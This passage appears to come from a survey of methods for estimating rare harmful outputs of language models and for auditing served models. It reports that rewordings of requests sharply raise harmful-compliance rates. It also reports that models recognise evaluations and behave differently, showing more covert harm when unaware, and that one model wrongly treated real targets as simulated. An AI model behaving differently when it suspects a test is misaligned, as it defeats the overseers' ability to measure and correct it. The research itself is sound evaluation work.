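Angell and colleagues built proposal models for the five models and 313 harmful requests in their sampling study. They started from each target model and shifted its internal activations so that it refused less often. A stronger shift produces more harmful responses but makes the weights less equal, so they added two ways to keep the proposal model close to the target.

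The first is mixing, which averages the next-token probabilities of the shifted model and the target at every step. If each contributes half, no token can be more than twice as probable under the target as under the mixture, but the product of these ratios over a hundred tokens can still be very large. The second is switching, which draws only the first tokens from the shifted model and lets the target write the rest. After the switch, the sampling and target probabilities are identical, so every later ratio is one. In the table, a switch after 100 tokens would make a 2,000-token response as useful as a 100-token one. Switching works best when the opening of a response largely decides whether the model goes on to help.

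An ideal proposal model would produce only flagged responses, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal p, so a single response would be enough to calculate p exactly. Building such a model would require already knowing p, so Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to look for the closest approximation. They drew responses under random combinations of shift strength, mixing and switching point, and weighted each response. They then chose the combination that made the flagged responses most probable, counting each in proportion to its weight. They used 10% of the requests to make this choice and applied the resulting proposal model to all of them.

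To test the method, they drew 1,000 responses per request from the proposal model and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 plain samples. Most of the estimates were close. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

This comparison is weakest for the rarest behavior. It excludes requests with no harmful response in 10,000 plain samples, which make up 26% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for Olmo 3 7B. Where plain sampling found exactly one harmful response, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so agreement with that count is weak evidence of accuracy. The 10,000 plain samples are also too few to confirm very large reductions in the number of samples needed, such as the factor of 2,500 that equal weights would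 give in the earlier example.

Angell and colleagues also estimated how often Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B flatter users or invent facts. They used 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. They chose questions likely to provoke the traits because the behavior would have been too rare on ordinary questions to check the estimates against plain sampling. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, which was much rarer than invention in these tests.

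Importance sampling can also miss every failure. For one request about making someone feel inferior, it estimated a probability of exactly zero for Qwen2.5 7B because the judge flagged none of the proposal model's responses. The true probability cannot be zero without cut-offs. For Phi-4, the estimate on the same request was 5 × 10⁻¹². Checking this by plain sampling is impractical, since it would take about 200 billion responses to expect a single failure. The estimate may be far too low if the proposal model missed the wordings Phi-4 would be most likely to use when it fails.

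### How rewording a request changes the probability

Because each estimate needs relatively few samples, Angell and colleagues could also study how the probability depends on wording. For each of 309 of the requests, they had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings, without any attempt to get around refusals. The harm probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. The table gives the estimates for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

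| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate, so the researchers checked the effect by sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. With the rewording, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B.

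A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to what users will see. An evaluator might measure an output's probability as 10⁻⁷ to within 9%, while a user who asks for the same thing in different words has a one in four chance of getting that output. Testing more wordings would usually be a better use of computation than making one estimate that precise.

### Proposal models for rarer behavior

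The cross-entropy method needs some flagged responses to choose between settings, and even a shifted model may not produce any if the behavior is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the target to serve as the proposal model. They reward a measurable stand-in for the behavior, such as the probability of a command that the failure would have to include. A penalty keeps the copy close to the target and becomes stricter when the effective sample size falls.

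They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ that depend on particular tokens appearing in the text, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of runs. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that a model meets a probability limit when the true value is close to that limit.

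The researchers could independently establish reference probabilities for these events. Harmful advice has no such reference and can take many more forms, so a stand-in may capture only some of them. Yang and colleagues point out that a stand-in that is too broad only wastes samples, while one that is too narrow can leave part of the behavior out of the estimate.

### Breaking a rare event into steps

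Sequential methods split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a score measures how close a response is to the behavior, the evaluator can set a series of rising levels, with the behavior itself as the last. Then

p = Pr(level 1) × Pr(level 2 | level 1) × … × Pr(level m | level m − 1)

A probability of one in a million could be the product of six probabilities of 10% each. To estimate them, the evaluator draws 1,000 responses, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, generates 1,000 variations on them that all score at least as high as the lowest of the 100, and repeats. If the responses in each round were independent, 6,000 in total would give a standard error of about 23% of the estimated probability. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million responses for the same precision. The real error is larger because variations on the same kept responses resemble one another. *Quantifying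 Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to random prompts.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to unfinished responses and samples only from the target model. Suppose the model has begun 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and 98 of them open with a refusal. At a checkpoint, the method separates the refusals from the other two responses and gives each group 50 continuations. The 50 refusals share a weight of 0.98, and the 50 copies of the other two share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If one of those copies ends in a harmful response, the estimated probability of a harmful response is 0.0004.

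Because each group keeps its total weight, poor sorting makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Liu and colleagues sort responses by the model's internal representations, which can indicate early whether a response will become harmful. An evaluator who later adopts a stricter or looser definition of harm can reuse the same responses, whereas a proposal model tuned to the old definition may rarely produce responses that meet the new one. However, the method can copy only openings that have already appeared. If one opening in 10,000 leads to harm, an initial set of 100 responses will usually not include one.

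Another approach is to learn to predict, from an unfinished response, how likely it is to end in the behavior, then copy the responses with high predictions and drop those with low ones. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls these predictions twist functions. For an empty response, a perfect twist function would equal p, so learning one is as hard as the original problem. Yang and colleagues note that when a behavior is either present or absent, learning a twist function requires examples of the behavior, which may be too rare to collect.

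In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) search for rare responses by repeatedly editing a finished one. They cut it at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result based on its score. They used this method to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, continues one particular opening with text that is very hard to read. They scored difficulty with a readability index that rises with the length of words and sentences. They ran the editing with ten increasing preferences for difficult text, then combined the results using weights that cancel those preferences.

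Dorman and colleagues' editing method used about 400 million tokens, roughly as many as the 4.2 million plain samples they drew for comparison. It gave estimates for events orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could detect. Doubling the number of edits changed some of the estimates for the rarest events by nearly 100%, so they consider those accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also found a failure that the training data would not have suggested. The model gave fairly high probabilities to texts made of one syllable repeated dozens of times, which were among the hardest texts.

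Readability suits this method because every edit makes a text slightly easier or harder to read. Password disclosure lacks this gradual change in score, since every response without the password scores zero. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities and found that it produced no examples of those rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the method's small edits, which rarely move between very different ways of producing the behavior.

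### Rare tokens from random prompts

A rare output can also come from an unusual prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) draws prompts at random from a defined distribution and estimates how often the model's most probable next token is a particular token that it almost never chooses. Decoding is greedy, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt.

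*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* used models with one, two and four layers, small enough to run on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts. These runs gave reference frequencies for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The frequencies are noisy for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times, which gives a standard error of about 50%. The paper then compared two approaches to estimating the probabilities, with each method limited to 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs.

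The importance sampling methods search for prompts that make the model choose the token, draw similar prompts more often, and reweight the results. Activation extrapolation records the model's activations on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the token, so it doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the token. One version splits each activation into two parts, one that favors the token and a remainder. Adding each first part to each remainder turns 65,000 prompts into 4.3 billion artificial activations, some of which may lead to the token even if no real prompt did. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true.

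Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates in Wu and Hilton's comparison, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling relies on finding inputs that produce the rare output, which can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, if a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of the prompt starts with 40 zeros in binary, finding such a prompt would take about a trillion attempts, but anyone who understood the mechanism could estimate the probability at about 2⁻⁴⁰. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for this reason, and gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

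Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate from blends of two models instead. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that rarely refuses, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and plot the logarithm of that rate against the blend's proportions. The points lie roughly on a straight line below 50% compliance. Extending that line to the original model gives an estimate of its compliance rate.

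Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests that the original model had not complied with in 100 attempts, predicting which would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it also beat importance sampling. However, the test measured how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates probabilities. The importance sampling they compared it with used the less safe model directly as its proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep weights stable. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

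### How to score the estimates

Comparing these methods requires a rule for scoring errors. Ordinary squared error is unsuitable, because an estimate of zero for a probability of 10⁻⁹ would look almost perfect. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio u of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = u − ln(u) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an evaluator would not have such probabilities for a real rare event.

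They propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

loss = ∫ from p to e of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. For any α, the loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

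Parulekar and Liu rescored the methods on Wu and Hilton's data without the adjustment. The importance sampling methods often found no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method, which applies splitting to the activations, gave less biased but more scattered estimates. With α at 1.5, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. With α at 2, extrapolation did better because that setting penalizes its overestimates less.

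The choice between these methods therefore depends on the consequences of an error. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept may prefer the method that tends to overestimate its probability. Someone choosing which of a thousand suspected failures to fix first needs accurate relative probabilities, and a bias that grows for the rarest events would distort the ranking.

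### Failures that the proposal model does not produce

An importance sampling estimate can look precise and still be badly wrong. Suppose the target model fails with probability 10⁻⁴. Half of this probability comes from responses that comply at once, and half from responses that refuse at first and then comply. The proposal model produces the first kind of failure in 20% of responses but the second in only 0.01%. About 95% of tests with 500 responses will contain no failure of the second kind. Their estimates will cluster around 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with nearly equal weights and an apparent error of 9%. In the remaining tests, a single failure of the second kind has a weight of 0.5 and raises the estimate to about 0.001, ten times the true value. The average over many tests is correct, but an evaluator usually runs only one.

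Effective sample size does not reveal the problem here, because it depends only on the responses the evaluator drew. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". By their measure of accuracy, the error that 95% of runs stay within, this method would be off by a factor of only about two.

Importance sampling is safer for showing that a risk exists than for showing that it is small. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it can exceed 20 times the true probability p in at most 5% of tests. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound on p, even if the proposal model misses whole kinds of failure. No similar rule gives an upper bound. Drawing half of the responses from the target and weighting every response by the resulting mixture would cap each weight at 2, but it would limit the probability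 of a kind of failure that the proposal model never produces no better than plain sampling does, because such failures could appear only among the target's own responses.

Comparing estimates from several proposal models built in different ways can expose some gaps. If one estimate is 10⁻⁶ and another is 10⁻⁴, the first has probably missed something. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, because all the models may miss the same failure.

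Plain sampling is the only direct way to check the accuracy of the special methods, and it is practical mainly where they are least needed. Angell and colleagues could check estimates for harmful responses with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, and Pernice and Aranguri down to about 10⁻⁵. Checks at 10⁻⁹ exist for single tokens and other simple events in small models, though some are rough. Applying these methods to a one-in-a-billion failure of a large assistant assumes they stay accurate for much rarer events and much larger models. Length is a further problem for agents, because their records can run to many thousands of tokens and the weights grow more unequal with each token.

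Most of the methods also need access to the model's weights, either to build a proposal model or to read internal activations. Dorman and colleagues' editing method can work from responses alone if the score can also be computed from them, but only on a service that lets the evaluator choose where a response restarts. As with exact calculation, outsiders would usually have to ask the company for the estimate, and they would also have to trust its choice of proposal model.

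## Whether results on test prompts carry over to deployment

Even an exact probability of a behavior applies to only one prompt, and users choose their own words. Angell and colleagues found that an ordinary rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude. Testing many prompts does not solve this problem if they differ from the ones users send in deployment.

Let p(x) be the behavior probability for prompt x, q(x) the share of real messages that consist of x, and t(x) its share of the test. Then

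deployment rate − test rate = Σ [q(x) − t(x)] × p(x)

Sampling more responses to each prompt gives a better estimate of p(x) but does not change the difference between q and t. If 1% of real messages are of a kind that the test omits, the rate of misbehavior in deployment could be as high as 1% even if the model never misbehaves on the test prompts.

A test can also miss failures because it has too few prompts, even if they come from the right distribution. A thousand prompts will probably not include the one prompt in 100,000 on which the model is most likely to fail. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast how likely the model is to fail on that prompt.

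### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

The evaluator measures the behavior probability p of each test prompt and converts it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line that relates each score to how rare it is:

score that one prompt in n exceeds = c × ln n + d

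To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, the evaluator puts n = 100,000 into the line and converts the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line because the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type by analogy with the training of language models, where the error falls as a power of the amount of computation. Picking the worst of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimization, so they expected a similar pattern. The analogy doesn't prove that this choice is right, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

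Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The highest behavior probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the other eight lie on the line between them. One prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest value and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest, so the line rises by 0.405 for each tenfold increase in n.

| Number of prompts n | Score | Behavior probability of the worst prompt |
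|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would have had only about a 0.02% chance of showing the behavior. But the forecast is sensitive to the ten highest probabilities. If the tenth-highest had been 1 in 100,000 and the highest had stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.28% instead of 1.7%.

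The same line gives three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest behavior probability among the n prompts, which is 1.7% for 100,000 prompts. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, about one in 51,000 for a threshold of 1%. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response shows the behavior when each prompt gets one response. For 100,000 prompts it is about 12%, much higher than the worst-query risk, because many prompts with small probabilities add to it.

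### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers measured between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and forecast the worst-query risk for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

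Most of these forecasts were about specific wording, not harmful responses in general. For worst-query and aggregate risk, the researchers calculated the probability of one chosen sentence that contained the answer. For behavior frequency, they used the probability of a keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. An attacker could exploit the keyword's probability only by writing the start of the model's answer, which not every service allows.

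The method was compared with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, whereas the method fits a line to only the ten highest scores. The table converts the average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Measure of risk | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
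| Behavior frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 prompts) | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

Across all settings for worst-query risk, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The typical error was a factor of 47, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer who makes one forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to.

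The study's introduction reports a better result for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, with 86% falling within a factor of ten. Each list of 100,000 prompts is long enough for only one such forecast, so with 19 questions and four models, the 86% is based on at most 76 forecasts.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line through the top ten underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate risk. In a related experiment on choosing between two models for automated red-teaming, Jones and colleagues found that the overestimates grew as they forecast further ahead.

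A smaller experiment came closer to what a safety team wants to know. The researchers drew 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the keyword. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for an evaluator who assumed that no later prompt would be worse than the worst test prompt. When no test prompt reached 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. This figure doesn't measure false alarms, because it excludes cases where no later prompt reached 50%. Checking for the keyword is also a crude test, because a refusal that mentions it would count as a success.

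The method also worked on prompts that were not attacks. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company uses to set up an assistant, and measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

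All these tests except the one for aggregate risk extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 or less in the number of prompts. For aggregate risk, the researchers built sets of up to 500,000 prompts by reusing some of the 100,000. A service with a billion messages a day would require extrapolating much further from a test of this size. In every experiment, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Their results therefore support forecasts about more prompts of the same kind, but do not show whether real users send such prompts.

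### RareTrap and the choice of prompt distribution

RareTrap, a method Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, defines an artificial distribution of prompts that other researchers can reproduce. It does not try to imitate real users. It draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where a small language model, called the surrogate, represents its tokens. RareTrap builds the prompt from the token nearest to each point and sends the resulting arbitrary string of text to the model under test.

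The researchers looked for two kinds of wasteful response, those with at least 20,000 tokens and those that consist almost entirely of repeated text. They tested ten open models with greedy decoding, so only the choice of prompt was random.

RareTrap uses subset simulation to reach rare failures, keeping the most extreme tenth of 1,000 prompts in each round. It then varies those prompts by slightly changing the random numbers used to generate them. Each round takes 900 new evaluations.

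Eshra and colleagues report that as few as 200 evaluations can be enough. In 16 of the 40 combinations of open model, surrogate and behavior, at least 20 of the first 200 prompts triggered the behavior, so the program stopped and reported the observed share. This was plain random sampling, without subset simulation. The other combinations took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. The lowest estimated probability was 0.041%, at which a plain sample of 3,700 prompts would contain only one or two failures. In four combinations where the researchers also ran plain sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% interval from the plain sample. They limit their accuracy claims to the range of probabilities in those four.

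The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. The table shows the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens when the surrogate is the tested model itself and when it is the small model Qwen3-0.6B.

| Tested model | Prompts built from the tested model | Prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
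| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron's probability differs by a factor of almost 60 between the two columns, even with the same decoding settings. For Mistral, the difference is in the opposite direction. Eshra and colleagues conclude that changing the surrogate changes the quantity being measured, and that a model has no single failure rate for RareTrap to measure. The probability depends on both the model and the prompt distribution. They call their results "controlled reference measures, not ... estimates of deployment prevalence".

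Using a fixed surrogate allows a fair comparison between models on the same prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the probability of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Eshra and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should rarely fail under any such distribution, so a high probability is a reason to investigate. A low probability is weaker evidence because another surrogate might give a much higher one.

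The researchers also tested two commercial models, using the providers' default sampling instead of greedy decoding. The probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at a high reasoning setting. These figures reflect randomness in the response as well as in the prompt. Claude's figure also reflects the whole service, including the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts.

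### When a model suspects a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would in deployment. This can happen even with a prompt copied from real traffic, if something else about the test reveals that it is a test. A larger sample doesn't correct for this difference, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

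Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.01% of responses when it suspects a test and in 1% when it does not. It suspects a test in 90% of evaluations and in 5% of real conversations. The two rates are then

test rate = 0.90 × 0.01% + 0.10 × 1% = 0.11%

deployment rate = 0.05 × 0.01% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.95%

With a million independent test responses, the 95% interval would run from about 0.10% to 0.12%. The true deployment rate is almost nine times as high, and no confidence bound calculated from the test would reveal this. Importance sampling and exact calculation have the same weakness, because they also give the probability for the prompt as it is presented in the test.

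AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. The figure does not show how often the model believed it was, or whether considering the possibility changed its behavior.

The LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which it behaves the same with or without that belief. A model could recognize every test and still give accurate results if its behavior were invariant. Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate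 of how those choices changed the model's behavior, so readers cannot tell how much or in which direction to adjust the reported rates.

Researchers can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by changing that awareness while keeping the task the same. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described experiments in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced that behavior. Ordinary tests would underestimate the risk for those models. Hobbhahn's organization, Apollo Research (2026), argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this kind of work, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

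A model may also behave worse in a test than in use if it believes nobody can be hurt. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI security incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The original incident involved real people, so this kind of mistaken belief can also cause harm outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

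### Deeper measurement or more realistic prompts

Researchers who favor measuring each prompt more deeply can cite the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. A model may refuse every request in a test and still have behavior probabilities that predict failures in deployment. Sampling one response per prompt discards that information, which a developer could use to act before the first failure.

This advantage depends on how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. In the invented example, calculating the probability of a chosen text for all 1,000 prompts would take 1,000 passes through the model. Without log-probabilities, the evaluator would have to sample. Sampling 100 responses to each prompt would give only about a 2% chance of seeing the behavior even once, so the evaluator would probably have nothing to extrapolate from. Sampling one response to each of 100,000 different prompts would raise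 that chance to about 12%. An outsider who can only sample therefore gains little from sampling each prompt many times when the behavior is this rare. Jones and colleagues suggest saving work by using importance sampling and by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst.

People who prefer to sample more realistic prompts reply that flaws in a test set carry over to any forecast based on it. If the test prompts are unlike anything users write, a more accurate estimate of the model's behavior on the worst prompts does not improve the forecast for users. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids this problem by starting from real conversations, but it cannot measure very rare behavior.

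A company with access to its own traffic, at least, can combine the two approaches. Jones and colleagues propose building test sets from past use or a small trial release, and continuing to track the highest behavior probability after deployment. The company could then update the forecast as new prompts arrive and check whether the scores still follow the line. To estimate the average rate of common failures, it should put most of its effort into collecting varied prompts. If a harm must not happen even once, the company also needs to know how likely its worst prompts are to cause it.

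## Auditing a served model by comparing distributions

A company can update its forecasts as new prompts arrive, but each forecast still applies to one model with one set of settings. The provider may serve users something different under the same name. For example, it may compress the model to save money, replace it with a newer version or change its system prompt. Changes can also be accidental, as in 2025, when infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

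To detect such a change, an auditor has to compare many responses from the service with many from a reference, because responses vary even when the model stays the same. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test.

### A test with three possible answers

Suppose an auditor asks a model to name a color, and the model always answers red, green or blue. The auditor collects 100 responses from each side.

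| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Service | 40 | 35 | 25 |

One measure of the distance between the two sets is the sum of the squared differences between the shares:

(0.60 − 0.40)² + (0.30 − 0.35)² + (0.10 − 0.25)² = 0.065

To find out how large a distance chance would give, the auditor pools all 200 responses, splits them randomly into two sets of 100 and recalculates the distance. If the service and the reference have the same output distribution, the real split is no different from a random one. Over many random splits, the distance averages about 0.012 and reaches the measured 0.065 in fewer than 1% of them, so the auditor can conclude that the service differs from the reference. With only 20 responses from each side in the same proportions, random splits would give an average distance of about 0.063, so a measured distance of 0.065 would be no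 evidence of a difference.

*AgentProv* (2026) uses this distance to compare which tools an AI agent chooses, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) audits services with five prompts that allow only a few answers. Such prompts can identify a model because models differ in how often they give each answer. When asked for a random number, for example, each model tends to give some numbers more often than others, and *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses this pattern as a fingerprint.

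### Model Equality Testing

Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so an auditor cannot count them like colors. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead measure how similar two responses to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sets is then

average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

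This is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Its expected value is zero when the two distributions are equal. To measure how much the distance varies by chance, Gao and colleagues drew both sets of samples from the reference 1,000 times and recorded the distance each time.

The experiments covered five open models, using 25 prompts and comparing ten 50-token responses per prompt from each side. The altered versions were either quantized (storing the model's numbers with fewer bits) or watermarked (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). With a 5% false alarm rate, the test's median power, or probability of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions.

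Comparing tokens position by position can also miss a difference completely. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, while another answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. Both models produce each word half the time at each position, so the expected distance is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the weights Meta had published. With a false alarm rate of 1%, chance would account for fewer than one of these on average. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

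### Ranking one response per prompt

A provider could hide a substitution by detecting repeated prompts and answering them with the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid repetition by sending each prompt to the service only once. They draw 100 responses to the same prompt from a local copy of the model, then score these and the service's response by how high their tokens tend to rank among the local model's next-token predictions. They then find the position of the service's score among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, these positions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest over many prompts.

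The researchers simulated services that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a quantized model, and averaged each test's power over these proportions. For 4-bit versions of three models, the rank test's average power was 39% to 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for the MMD test. The rank test's average power was only about 5% for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, no better than the false alarm rate.

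### Services with different but legitimate settings

The comparison assumes that the auditor knows the provider's settings. Providers often don't document them, and a different temperature or a penalty on repeated words changes the output distribution even when the model is the same. An audit for model substitution therefore has to allow for the range of distributions that an honest provider could produce.

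In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) calibrated several tests against 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of each model, then simulated a provider that secretly answers 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests and short responses, the rank test and the MMD test both had zero power. The researchers had adapted these rival tests themselves and used only two responses per prompt for the MMD test, but the MMD test also detected nothing in a separate check with ten per prompt.

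Their own method relies on the fact that changing the settings shifts all responses, while partial substitution makes only some responses unusual. They calculate how surprising each response is under the claimed model, choose the temperature at which the whole batch looks typical, and count the responses that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. In one case, the test raises an alarm if more than 8 of 200 responses exceed that threshold.

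The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 real services that appeared honest. When a substitute model answered 10% of the requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It detected one deployment of that release at most 7% of the time on long responses, even when that deployment answered a quarter of the requests.

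### Tracking a service over time

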